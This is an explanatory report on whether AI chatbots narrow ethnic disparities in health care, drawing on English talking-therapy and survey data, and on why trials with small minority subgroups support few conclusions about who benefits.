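# Ethnic minorities and AI health tools: what small samples can show about who benefits

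## The access gap and the case for chatbots

In many countries, ethnic minority patients get less health care than the majority population, or get it later. Researchers call such gaps health disparities, meaning differences between population groups in health, access to care or quality of care that people judge avoidable. Some researchers now propose chatbots, or conversational agents, as a partial remedy. These are programs that people talk to in text or speech. They cost little per conversation, they work at night, and patients can use them without a neighbour or relative finding out. It is unclear whether chatbots narrow the gap, partly because the relevant studies seldom include many minority patients.

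Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating access (reaching care), use (actually using a tool) and benefit (being healthier for it) as the same thing. A hospital can put a chatbot on its website in six languages and see that few Bengali speakers open it, without learning whether those few got better. Candio and Ooms (2026) arrange these outcomes in a causal chain in which digital health literacy leads to access and use, which change health behaviour, which changes health. Groups can differ at any link. A tool may increase one group's use more than another's, and the same increase in use may benefit one group more. Candio and Ooms found 35 systematic reviews on digital tools and equity, but mapped them only onto the access-and-use part of the chain.

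### How the US and the UK record ethnicity

An ethnic minority group is a numerical minority in the country under study, and countries define the groups differently. US federal agencies follow a standard from the Office of Management and Budget. Its 1997 version has one question on whether a person is Hispanic or Latino and a separate question on race, with five categories: White, Black or African American, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander. A 2024 revision merged the questions and added a Middle Eastern or North African category, but much published research uses the 1997 version.

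British surveys and health services ask people to pick an ethnic group from a census list of about 18 options, which researchers collapse into broader groups. The list has no Hispanic option. In English mental health data, "Asian" mostly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background, whereas in the US it also covers large Chinese, Filipino and Vietnamese populations. "Black" in England combines Caribbean and African communities with different migration histories. A finding about Asian patients in London is therefore weak evidence about Asian patients in California.

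### The gap in English talking therapies

In 2008 the National Health Service (NHS) in England launched a programme of free psychological treatment for depression and anxiety, now called NHS Talking Therapies. Patients can come through their general practitioner (GP) or refer themselves by phone or online form. Harwood, Rhead and colleagues (2023), in *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users*, followed 85,800 people referred to the programme in four South London boroughs between 2013 and 2016. About 65% of them received an assessment, and 70% of those had at least one treatment session.

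The researchers found that minority patients were less likely than White British patients to refer themselves. They had expected the opposite, because earlier work had suggested that self-referral made the service fairer. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Compared with White British patients, the odds ratios for self-referral rather than GP referral were 0.67 for Black African patients, 0.65 for Asian patients and 0.80 for patients of Mixed ethnicity. Black Caribbean patients had nearly twice the odds of arriving through a community service, such as a job centre, a charity or the probation service. Almost every minority group was also less likely to get an assessment after referral, and less likely to start treatment after assessment.

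These ratios can make the gaps seem larger than they are. *Factors Influencing Online Mental Health Forum Use* (Heapy, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) gives the percentages from the same South London work. About 46% of White British patients referred themselves, compared with 40.8 to 43.4% in the three groups with lower odds. Among patients who had an assessment, 72.4% of White British patients started treatment, compared with 66.1 to 67.5% of minority patients. The 66.1% figure corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.74, or about six fewer people starting treatment for every hundred assessed.

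Ethnicity was missing from the records of 18.5% of patients, ranging from 6% in Lewisham to 34% in Southwark. Staff asked about ethnicity at triage or first assessment, so people who dropped out early were probably more likely to have none recorded. Harwood and colleagues filled in the missing entries using a statistical method that pulls the overall ethnic mix towards each borough's census figures, and compared the results with those from complete records alone. Most findings agreed, but for the small "Other" group the odds ratio for getting an assessment was 0.55 with the missing entries filled in and 1.10 without. The researchers also had no usable data on income or on how ill people were before referral, and could not tell whether untreated patients found help elsewhere.

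Service records miss people who never contact a service. England's Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey can reach them because it interviews a random sample of adults in private households. *Prevalence of common mental disorders and treatment receipt* (Ahmad, McManus and colleagues, 2022) compares about 7,200 participants from 2007 with 7,400 from 2014. It counts as treatment any current antidepressant or therapy, or a consultation about mental health in the past year, and adjusts for symptoms, age, education, housing and occupation. The odds ratio for receiving treatment, comparing Black with White British participants, fell from 0.68 in 2007 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.23) to 0.23 in 2014 (0.13 to 0.40). The interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, so the 2014 sample rules out equal odds of treatment but the 2007 sample does not. The paper also gives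 an odds ratio of 0.62 for Asian participants, but the year is 2014 in the abstract and 2007 in the results section.

The treatment gap widened between the two surveys. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the growth in treatment to medication, above all among White British women. Similar proportions of Black and White British participants were in counselling or therapy, though the confidence intervals were wide. They also cite interview research in which minority patients found medication less acceptable than talking therapy but were offered medication more readily. Some of the gap in "any treatment" may therefore reflect an unmet preference for talking therapy, which is a different problem from people never reaching a service and may need a different remedy.

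In the newest round of the survey, from 2023/4, Asian, Black and Mixed groups were again less likely than White British adults to be in treatment. The Asian group had the lowest share this time, whereas in 2014 Ahmad and colleagues had found the lowest odds among Black participants. These are the age-standardised shares of adults who were receiving medication or therapy, as Clery, Morris and colleagues report in *Mental health treatment and service use*:

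| Ethnic group | In treatment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| White British | 18.4% | 16.9 to 20.0 |
| Other White | 16.7% | 11.7 to 23.4 |
| Mixed, multiple or other | 9.5% | 5.8 to 15.2 |
| Black or Black British | 8.2% | 5.0 to 13.3 |
| Asian or Asian British | 4.1% | 2.4 to 7.0 |

Clery and colleagues distinguish need (what a professional would judge a person to require) from demand (what people themselves want) and utilisation (what they take up). The table measures utilisation in the whole sample. Too few minority participants had symptoms for a separate analysis of people in need, so Clery and colleagues say it is unclear whether the differences represent a real disparity in unmet need. Bell (2025), in *What does the Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey tell us*, draws a firmer conclusion from the same survey. Rates of common mental health conditions looked similar across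 groups, so Bell infers that support for minority groups is inadequate, but acknowledges that small samples limit the data and calls for larger ones. The 2023/4 figures alone justify only the cautious reading. Bell's reading has some support from 2014, when Ahmad and colleagues could adjust for symptoms and still found the gap.

The evidence on who enters the service is less clear. Heapy and colleagues found that, nationally, Black people made up 4.4% of those who attended at least one Talking Therapies session and 3.1% of those with a common mental health problem. For Asian people the shares were 7.4% and 5.8%. By that measure, neither group is underrepresented. But the estimates of need come from the Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey, which has small minority samples, and Heapy and colleagues ran no statistical tests on the comparison. Analysts at the NHS Race & Health Observatory examined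 a decade of patient records and reached the opposite conclusion. According to the GP magazine Pulse, they found that minority patients had lower access, longer waits and fewer courses of treatment after assessment. Outcomes were also worse for every minority group except Chinese patients, though that gap had narrowed. In both the South London and national records, minority patients were less likely to continue after assessment. Whether they are also less likely to enter the service depends on the place, the years and the measure of need.

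### The argument for chatbots

Chatbots work in very different ways. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a 2026 review, describes rule-based systems, which follow a decision tree. The program asks a question, the user picks or types an answer, and fixed rules select the next line. Clinicians can check every reply in advance, but the program fails when a user says something its designers did not foresee. A chatbot built on a language model generates new replies by predicting what text should come next, based on patterns in a huge body of training text. It can answer almost anything, in many languages, but its answers can be wrong even when they are fluent. Retrieval-based systems fall between the two and choose the most suitable reply to what the user has written. Rajan (2026), in *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure*, criticizes researchers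 for pooling all of these as "AI chatbots", which hides the features responsible for any effects. A result for a scripted program from 2018 may not apply to a language model, or vice versa.

The case for chatbots as a remedy for disparities rests on a chain of claims:

1. Cost, opening hours, language, stigma and distrust keep some minority patients from care they need. Surveys and interviews can test this, provided they reach people who never contacted a service.
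2. A chatbot removes some of those barriers. Opening hours and price are matters of fact about the product. Testers can check language by putting the same questions to it in several languages and dialects, and surveys can measure trust group by group.
3. With the barriers lower, more of these patients ask for help. Records from before and after a launch give a first indication. A trial that randomly assigns clinics or people to get the tool gives a better one.
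4. More requests lead to more care. Only records that follow people from first contact to treatment can show this.
5. More care leads to better health. This takes a randomised trial that measures symptoms or disease and enrols enough minority patients to say something about them.

All five could be true and the gap could still stay the same, because the chain describes improvement only for minority patients, while the gap also depends on how much the majority improves. Suppose that 20% of the majority and 10% of a minority group get treatment, and a chatbot brings in another 5% of each group. Both groups gain, but the gap remains ten points. If poor connections or clumsy translation halve the effect in the minority group, the gap grows to 12.5 points, although nobody is worse off than before. To narrow the gap, the tool has to work better for minority patients than for the majority, and that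 is much harder to show than that the tool works.

Versions of this argument appear across medicine. Rajan notes that chatbots are cheap to scale, multilingual and able to operate where health workers are scarce. *Examining the Accuracy and Reproducibility of Responses to Nutrition Questions* tested the language model GPT-4 on diet in inflammatory bowel disease. It argues that minority patients face longer waits and have more difficulty reaching specialists, and that a model that explains their disease, in their own language if needed, could help them deal with their doctors. In *Balancing risks and benefits*, clinicians rated multilingual support and round-the-clock availability among the main advantages of chatbots in mental health care. Even *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* acknowledges that patients can use a chatbot without making an appointment or travelling.

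There is evidence of barriers, though it is mostly qualitative. Heapy and colleagues summarise a review of five interview studies with 123 minority participants in the UK, who described money problems, language difficulties, not knowing what services existed, stigma, and racism from health workers. In Heapy and colleagues' own interviews, one participant explained the stigma by saying that "if one person has a problem, the whole family looks bad". Heapy and colleagues argue for online peer-support forums much as others argue for chatbots, because forums are also free, usually anonymous and accessible from anywhere, but they call the proposed advantages speculative.

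But a chatbot cannot address everything on that list. NHS therapy is free, so the price of treatment cannot explain the English gap, although lost wages and bus fares may explain part of it. Some English services now use chatbots for self-referral, but the best-supported English gap arises later, between assessment and treatment. Patients referred by a chatbot see the same staff and join the same waiting list as everyone else. Distrust is another problem. Ahmad and colleagues cite research in which people stayed away because they feared coercive treatment or surveillance by social services. Software that stores what they type may not reassure them, especially if it carries the logo of the institution they distrust.

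### The argument against

Opponents first point to the digital divide, the uneven spread of devices, connections and the skills to use them. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a US civil rights organisation, published a report on AI in health care in November 2026 with the drug company Sanofi. According to San Bernardino American News' *NAACP Warns AI Could Worsen Black Health Disparities* (2026), the report counts about 3.8 million Black Americans in homes without a broadband subscription. Chris Pernell, who directs the association's Center for Health Equity, warned there that AI could widen disparities if existing gaps in care and internet access persist. The broadband figure probably overstates how many people a text chatbot would exclude, since a phone may be enough. But phone owners can still face other obstacles. *User needs and design opportunities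 for a conversational agent for tuberculosis treatment* lists unstable networks, unreliable power and text-heavy screens that are hard for older or less-educated users among the obstacles to digital tools.

A chatbot can answer in Spanish and still be hard for patients to understand. Cheng, Anampa and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions*, judged that chatbots could give good-quality answers to Spanish cancer questions, but that the answers needed to be easier to read and act on. An accurate answer at a university reading level is less useful to patients who struggle to read it, who are often the ones who most need help. Research on attitudes can also miss people who face barriers to using chatbots. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, which asked ethnic minority participants in the UK about a sexual health chatbot,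 reports that its sample may under-represent people with little access to technology.

In Berkshire, a county west of London, the NHS runs a free, anonymous online mental health forum. Asian people make up 17.1% of the county's population, 12.7% of those who started talking therapy and 6.7% of the forum's users, according to Heapy and colleagues. Black people make up 3.8% of the population, 4.3% of therapy patients and 1.7% of forum users. The forum reached both groups less well than ordinary therapy did, though this comparison is rough because it covers one forum and the periods do not quite match. Elsewhere, Black respondents made up 10.6% of a survey of users of a charity's forum for young people, far above their share of the population. Interviews with 14 people, 11 of them South Asian and none Black, suggest that such differences arise partly because people join a forum when someone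 they trust tells them about it. Forums differ from chatbots, but the Berkshire figures are evidence against the assumption that removing cost, travel and embarrassment is enough to reach minority patients.

The other objection is that chatbots could replace human care, and it would stand even if everyone had a good phone and a fast connection. *AI chatbots cannot replace human interactions* (Brown and Halpern, 2021) rejects chatbots as a substitute for human contact in the pursuit of more inclusive mental health care. Chatbots save the most money where staff are scarcest, which is often where minority patients live. A health system short of funds therefore has a reason to give therapists to some districts and software to others, which would improve access on paper. *Achieving health equity through conversational AI* (Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues, 2024), which drew on 17 guidelines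 and consultations with 33 ethnically diverse stakeholders, also describes both the promise of wider access and growing concerns about inclusion.

Supporters reply that the alternative is often no care at all. Rajan takes seriously the view that any accessible guidance may be better than none, and so favours light checks for low-stakes tools and strict ones for tools that deal with chronic illness or mental health crises. One clinician in *Balancing risks and benefits* expected chatbots to leave therapists more time for complex cases. Much of the dispute depends on what care a given patient would otherwise have received. In the NAACP report, 19% of people who use AI for health information said they turned to it because they could not afford to see a provider. Supporters can argue that these people now have some help, while doubters can argue that they have been given a reason to stop asking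 for a doctor. A trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list can test the supporters' claim, but testing the doubters' claim requires a comparison with human care, or records of staff contact before and after a launch.

Whether a chatbot adds to human care or replaces it also depends on what health systems decide when they set budgets. In *AI in Health Care* (2026), an interview from the US health policy organisation KFF, the emergency physician Uché Blackstock argued that the communities these tools are meant to serve should help govern them, alongside regulators and review boards.

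## Why a small subgroup supports few conclusions

Researchers can use fairly simple arithmetic to work out how many minority patients a trial must include to show whether a chatbot makes them healthier. One hypothetical trial can illustrate most of this arithmetic.

Suppose researchers recruit 200 people with depression and randomly assign 100 to a chatbot and 100 to usual care. Twenty of the participants belong to an ethnic minority, and 10 of those get the chatbot. After eight weeks, everyone fills in a symptom questionnaire. Questionnaires use different scales, so the researchers express the result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the usual-care group to about its 69th percentile.

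### The margin of error in a 200-person trial

If the researchers ran the same trial again with different people, they would get a somewhat different answer. The standard error measures how far such answers typically stray from the true value by chance. For the difference between two averages it is

√(σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂)

where σ is the standard deviation and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two arms of the trial. Measuring the outcome in standard deviations makes σ equal to 1. With 100 people in each arm, the standard error is √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.14. With ten in each arm it is 0.45. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Suppose the chatbot users do better than the others by exactly 0.5 in both ethnic groups:

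| Group | Chatbot + usual care | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 + 100 | 0.14 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Majority | 90 + 90 | 0.15 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Minority | 10 + 10 | 0.45 | −0.4 to 1.4 |

Overall, the chatbot very probably helps, though the benefit could be small or large. The minority result is compatible with the chatbot making people worse, doing nothing, or helping nearly three times as much as it does on average. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many people. To estimate the minority effect as precisely as the overall effect, the researchers would need 200 minority participants, as many people as they recruited in all.

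The 0.5 in the bottom row is a subgroup effect, the effect of the chatbot within one group. Whether the chatbot narrows a health gap depends on the interaction, which is the difference between the effects in two groups. The standard error of the interaction combines the errors of both effects and equals √(0.15² + 0.45²), or 0.47. Nearly all of it comes from the 20 minority participants. The two effects in the table are identical, so the estimated interaction is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.9. The true difference in effects could therefore be larger than the chatbot's average benefit, in either direction.

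### How many people it takes to detect a difference

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens in 5% of trials when there is no effect. Power is the chance that a trial reaches significance when an effect of a given size exists, and trial planners usually aim for 80%. That requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus another 0.84 so that 80% of repeated trials would pass that threshold.

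The standard error of the main effect, the average effect across everyone, is 2/√N, where N is the total number of participants. Setting 0.5 equal to 2.8 × 2/√N gives an N of about 125, so the 200-person trial is comfortably large enough for its main purpose.

For the interaction, let p be the minority share of the sample. The variance (the square of the standard error) is 4/(Np) for the minority effect and 4/[N(1 − p)] for the majority effect. When researchers subtract one effect from the other, the variances add up to

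4/[N p(1 − p)]

With groups of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is 4/√N, twice that of the main effect. If the true interaction is 0.25, the two groups' benefits differ by half the average benefit. For 0.25 to equal 2.8 standard errors, the study needs about 2,000 people, or about 5,600 if the minority makes up 10% of the sample.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, gives the same derivation for equal groups. Doubling the standard error multiplies the required sample by four, and halving the effect multiplies it by four again. The doubling follows from algebra, but the halving is an assumption that drew objections in the comments, and the post includes the caveat that the multiple depends on it. Researchers need only four times the sample if a treatment's effect is 30 in one group and 10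 in the other, and no more people than for the main effect if it is 40 in one group and zero in the other.

When the minority group is small, a trial needs many participants to show that a tool benefits one group more than another. Suppose a chatbot has an effect of 0.5 standard deviations for the majority and none for the minority. If a tenth of participants belong to the minority, a trial needs about 1,400 people to detect this difference with 80% power. A 200-person trial with the same proportion would detect it less than one time in five. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* gives a similar example from cancer research. A trial of a breast cancer drug needs 120 patients per arm to detect a hazard ratio (the ratio of the rates at which an event, such as relapse, happens in the two arms) of 1.5. If the drug does nothing for the half of patients with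 low-grade tumours and the hazard ratio is 2 for the rest, the trial needs 449 patients per arm to detect the difference between the two groups.

The minority share matters in a slightly unexpected way. These are the numbers for an interaction of 0.25 at 80% power, rounded:

| Minority share of sample | Total participants | Minority participants |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,600 | 530 |
| 10% | 5,600 | 560 |
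| 20% | 3,100 | 630 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The right-hand column never falls below about 500, however many majority participants the researchers add. A team with 60 minority participants cannot make up for its small subgroup by recruiting another 10,000 majority participants. Oversampling, which means recruiting minority participants beyond their share of the population, can save the team a lot of money.

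### Mistakes that small subgroups invite

The most common mistake is to read "no significant difference by ethnicity" as "works equally well". Suppose the true interaction is 0.25 and the chatbot helps minority patients about half as much as it helps the majority. The 200-person trial has 8% power to detect this difference. In 92 of every 100 such trials, the researchers could accurately report no significant difference, and readers would wrongly conclude that the chatbot works equally well for both groups.

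To claim equal effects, researchers have to choose a margin in advance, say 0.25, and check whether the whole interval for the interaction lies between -0.25 and 0.25. In the 200-person trial, no result could meet this standard, because the 90% interval that analysts normally use for this purpose extends almost 0.8 on either side of the estimate. If the minority made up 10% of participants and the effects were truly equal, researchers would need about 6,100 people for an 80% chance of confirming equality.

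Unequal subgroup sizes make such tests even weaker. *Testing for subgroup treatment effect consistency in the Cox model* (2026) reports simulated trials of 800 people, 80% of whom had no event, such as a relapse, during follow-up. The hazard ratios in the two subgroups differed by a factor of 1.25, well within the permitted factor of 2, so a good test should have found them consistent. The more powerful of two tests did so in 33% of simulations when the subgroups were the same size and in 18% when the sizes differed.

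The opposite mistake is to find a significant effect in the majority and a non-significant one in the minority, and to conclude that the tool works only for the majority. If the true effect is 0.5 in both groups, the 200-person trial has a 92% chance of a significant result among the 180 majority participants but a 20% chance among the 20 minority participants. In nearly three out of four such trials, researchers would therefore find a significant effect only in the majority, although the chatbot works equally well in both groups. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*, a protocol for a review of how trials handle subgroups, criticises this strategy because it does not check whether chance could explain the apparent difference. Researchers can check this with a test of the interaction.

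*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), which accompanies the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, gives the same advice. It recommends reporting the estimated difference between subgroup effects with its confidence interval, not just a P value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no true difference). It also warns that interaction tests typically have low power. Many researchers have not used these tests. CONSORT cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, and only 42% of those used an interaction test. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* cites four reviews in which the share of trials using a formal test ranged from 6% to 43% between 1985 and 2006. The reviews looked at different kinds of trial, so these figures are poor evidence of a trend.

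Significant results from small subgroups are usually exaggerated. In the minority group of 20, an estimate has to exceed about 0.88 to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.5, every significant estimate is too large, and they average about 1.1, more than twice the true effect. The exaggeration is worse for interactions. When the true interaction is 0.25, significant estimates in the right direction average about 1.1, over four times the true value, and about one significant result in 13 is in the wrong direction. The Columbia post reports a similar result for equal groups. A trial with 80% power for a main effect has 10% power for an interaction half that size, and significant estimates of that interaction average over three times its true value.

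A headline that a chatbot is "twice as effective for Black users", based on a few dozen people, is weak evidence that it is more effective for them at all. Journals and reporters prefer striking findings, so readers mostly see the exaggerated ones.

### An HIV vaccine that seemed to work for some groups

The chance of a false positive also rises with the number of subgroups tested. If a treatment has no effect and researchers run ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A trial team can easily reach ten tests by looking separately at four ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands.

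The best-known racial example is the trial of an HIV vaccine made by the California company VaxGen, which announced in 2003 that the vaccine had failed. *Publication bias in situ* (Phillips, 2004) reproduces the results, in which 191 of 3,330 vaccinated volunteers (5.7%) had become infected, compared with 98 of 1,679 (5.8%) who received a placebo. But among Black volunteers, 4 of 203 who were vaccinated had become infected, compared with 9 of 111 who received a placebo. Infections were also less frequent with the vaccine than with the placebo among Asian volunteers and those in the "other" category. VaxGen suggested that the vaccine might hold promise for some populations. Researchers criticised the company for highlighting an unplanned comparison and not correcting for multiple tests, and shareholders sued.

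In Science News' *Mixed Results*, one of the trial's investigators said the apparent protection of Black volunteers probably wasn't due to chance, while the virologist Jack Nunberg called the numbers of infections "incredibly small". About two thirds of the Black volunteers received the vaccine, so if it did nothing, about 8 of their 13 infections should have occurred among vaccinated people, but only 4 did. The finding therefore rests on about four fewer infections than expected. Most of the Black volunteers were also women, so a difference between the sexes could have looked like a difference between races.

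*Ethnic differences in the adaptation rate of HIV gp120* gives a P value of 0.012 for the result in non-white volunteers, and 0.13 after adjustment for multiple tests. Phillips simulated a useless vaccine and found that in about 20% of simulations, at least one racial group, or combination of groups, showed a reduction as large as the 63% seen in non-white volunteers. For combinations that included Black volunteers but not white ones, the figure was 2.1%. Which figure is right depends on whether the question was always about Black volunteers or about any group that happened to do well. Phillips thinks the company would have promoted whichever group looked good.

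Phillips and CONSORT differ on how much planning helps. CONSORT describes analyses that researchers specified in the trial protocol as much more reliable than those that the data suggested. Phillips calls the argument over whether VaxGen had planned its racial analysis absurd, since the company's intentions are not evidence about the vaccine. CONSORT's position is more useful in practice, because a short list fixed in advance limits the chances for a false alarm. But Phillips is right that a plan does not make 13 infections more informative, and that correcting for multiple tests leaves the exaggerated estimate unchanged. The correction also reduces power. If the researchers in the 200-person trial ran ten tests and applied the usual correction, lowering the significance level from 5% to 0.5%, their chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5 in the minority group would fall from 20% to about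 5%.

Phillips proposes publishing every subgroup result with equal prominence, including the apparent harm to white volunteers. Analysts can also shrink extreme subgroup estimates towards the overall result, a method called partial pooling.

### Small numbers in accuracy and safety tests

Many studies of health chatbots check how often the program is right, or whether anyone is harmed, rather than running a trial. Small subgroups also limit what these counts can show, often more than the size of the study suggests.

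Suppose a chatbot screens 100 minority users for depression and detects nine of the ten who are depressed. The observed detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. If the true rate were only 56%, the chatbot would still catch at least nine of ten cases about one time in 40. If it also detects 90 of 100 depressed majority users, the observed rates are identical, but the majority interval is 82% to 95%. The chatbot could still be missing more than twice as large a share of cases in the minority as in the majority.

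The 90 minority users without depression add nothing to that estimate. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that when an audit compares detection rates across groups, the effective sample is the number of true cases in the smaller group. They tested an audit procedure on synthetic patient data into which they had built known disparities. Across 15 ways of dividing the patients, the size of a gap was only a moderate guide to how often the audit flagged it as significant (a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the audit could detect for that grouping. An audit that finds no disparity can therefore mean that none exists, that the auditors looked at the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and the output looks the same in each case. Synthetic data cannot show how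 common this is in hospitals, but the same arithmetic applies there.

Safety claims often rest on an absence of observed harm. If 30 minority users try a chatbot and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be almost 10%. Even if each user had a 9.5% chance of harm, there would be a 5% chance that all 30 avoided it (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the rule of three: with no events among n people, the upper limit of the 95% interval is about 3/n. It recommends the rule for samples above 30, because the approximation is crude for smaller ones. In the 200-person trial, only ten minority participants used the chatbot. With no harm among ten people, the exact upper limit is 26%.

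To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 for a rare but serious harm, such as a chatbot mishandling a suicidal user, researchers would need about 3,000 users from the group without a single incident. They would also need a way to detect incidents, because a user who closes the app and never returns may leave no trace of what went wrong. According to the same paper on adverse effects, it matters how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm.

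### Problems that more participants do not fix

Imprecision comes from having too few participants, and it shrinks as researchers add more. Discussions of AI and minority health often confuse it with three other problems: unrepresentative samples, categories that hide differences, and sparse training data.

Unrepresentative participants produce bias, an error that pushes every estimate in the same direction and does not shrink as the sample grows. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (Chiolero, 2026) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. In early 2021, a survey of American Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points, with a tiny margin of error that made the wrong estimate look certain. An online panel of about 1,000 people a week that followed good survey practice came close to the official figure.

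UK Biobank had a similar problem. Its more than 500,000 volunteers were only 5.5% of the people it invited, and they were healthier and better educated than the general population. When researchers reweighted the volunteers to resemble the population the study had meant to recruit, they found that nearly all the associations they examined between demographic variables were biased, and some changed sign.

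The 20 minority participants in the chatbot trial might all have come from a university mailing list. Recruiting another 2,000 from the same list would give a precise estimate of how the chatbot works for minority graduates, but not a good estimate for an older patient who reads English with difficulty and shares a phone with a relative. A confidence interval would not show this problem, because it reflects only uncertainty due to chance.

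Pooling ethnic groups can hide differences between them even when the sample is large and representative. Suppose that half of the minority participants are Indian and half Bangladeshi, and that the chatbot's true effect is 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other, for an average of 0.5. If the majority effect is also 0.5, an interaction test comparing "Asian" with "White" will correctly find no difference, however many people the researchers recruit. The pooled result will hide how little one group gains. Analysing the two groups separately reveals the difference but makes the estimates less precise. With five people per arm in each group, the standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.63.

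A single "Black" category in the South London referral records would have obscured the different routes by which Black African and Black Caribbean patients reached therapy. A finding about "non-white volunteers" can also refer to different people in two reports on the same trial. In the vaccine results that Phillips reproduces, non-white volunteers made up 10% of the trial. In the later account, which lists Hispanic volunteers as a separate group, they made up 17%.

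Sparse training data is a separate problem from having few participants in a study. A model can perform badly for a group because developers trained it on few records from that group, and a study with thousands of minority participants would measure the poor performance accurately but not correct it. Developers could also train a model on abundant minority data and then test it on only 20 people from that group, too few to show whether it worked well for them.

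Most of the evidence here comes from prediction models, not chatbots. According to Roy and colleagues' summary, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) found that chest X-ray classifiers missed disease most often in people in more than one disadvantaged group, even though the models' overall accuracy looked excellent. Roy and colleagues suggest that those groups were too small to influence training, but this is their interpretation, not a finding.

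More records do not always help. Roy and colleagues describe work by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) on a widely used American program for identifying patients who need extra care. The program gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients because its developers had used past health spending as a stand-in for illness, and the health system had spent less on Black patients. Adding more Black patients with the same spending records would have reinforced the error.

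### When a result carries over without a representative sample

There is a respectable argument that worry about who takes part in a trial is misplaced. A drug that lowers blood pressure by blocking a receptor should do so in anyone who has the receptor, and researchers test hypotheses on mice without sampling them randomly. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a recent primer, argues that a study's scientific value depends on whether it allows valid comparisons, and that matching the make-up of a population can reduce precision. On this view, the average effect in the 200-person trial is a reasonable estimate for minority patients too, and separate evidence for each group is helpful but not essential.

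Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch had argued that researchers should avoid representative samples. In *When it comes to scientific inference* (2013), their reply to commentators, they accept that describing the health of a specific population requires a representative sample. For studying causes, they prefer deliberately chosen groups, and they quote with approval a commentary by Richiardi and colleagues that recommends non-representative samples as a way of "ensuring that there are adequate numbers in each of the ethnic groups". Their argument against representativeness is therefore no defence of a trial with 20 minority participants. A sample that mirrors the population includes few people from a small minority, so researchers who suspect that the effect differs by ethnicity should include more of them than a proportional sample would.

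*Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* (Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani, 2025) sets out when a result carries over from a sample to a target population. The cause has to work through the same mechanism, with the same strength, in both. Any other factors that influence the outcome, either directly or at a step between cause and outcome, also need to be distributed in the same way. Everything else can differ, including ethnicity itself, unless it goes along with something that changes the effect.

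Their main example is the HIV drug efavirenz, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998 after American trials. The drug works by the same mechanism in Zimbabwe, but a gene variant that slows its breakdown in the body is much more common there, so the American findings on side effects did not apply. Other researchers have argued that doctors could compensate by adjusting the dose, but this may not be possible when the mechanism differs. Sikorski and colleagues point to sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, where the effects of drugs that block one immune signal depend on which bacterium caused the illness.

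Chiolero treats transportability, or how well findings from one population apply to another, as a matter of degree. Researchers can adjust for differences if they have measured the factors that change the effect, know how common these are in the target population, and have enough participants at each level. Suppose the chatbot's effect is 0.6 for people who read its language fluently and 0.2 for those who do not, and that 95% of majority patients and 60% of minority patients are fluent. Researchers can then calculate an expected effect of 0.58 (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2) for majority patients and 0.44 for minority patients without estimating effects separately by ethnicity.

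The calculation assumes that only fluency matters and that the researchers know the effect among non-fluent readers. In the 200-person trial, those proportions imply about 17 non-fluent participants (nine from the majority and eight from the minority), with a standard error of nearly 0.5 for their effect. The estimate of 0.2 could easily have come out as 0.7 or −0.3, so the adjusted result still depends on a small group, though a different one.

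The case for applying trial results to minority patients is strongest for treatments that depend on widely shared biology and weaker for chatbots, which work through conversation. A chatbot's effect plausibly depends on reading ability, trust in the institution behind it, how well it understands the way a person describes distress, and what care that person would otherwise have received. Several of these factors differ between ethnic groups in the countries where researchers run the trials. If a team measures them and includes enough people at each level, it has a case for applying its average result to minority patients. Without those measurements, the team is assuming that the result applies, and 20 minority participants are too few to support or refute that assumption.

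## Audits of who takes part in the studies

Researchers have counted the minority participants in hundreds of trial reports and regulatory documents. They did not retest the tools, so their counts cannot settle whether a tool works differently for a minority group. An app may work well for Black patients or fail them, whether it was tested on two Black participants or 500. But the counts show how much evidence there could be about a group and whether anyone looked for it.

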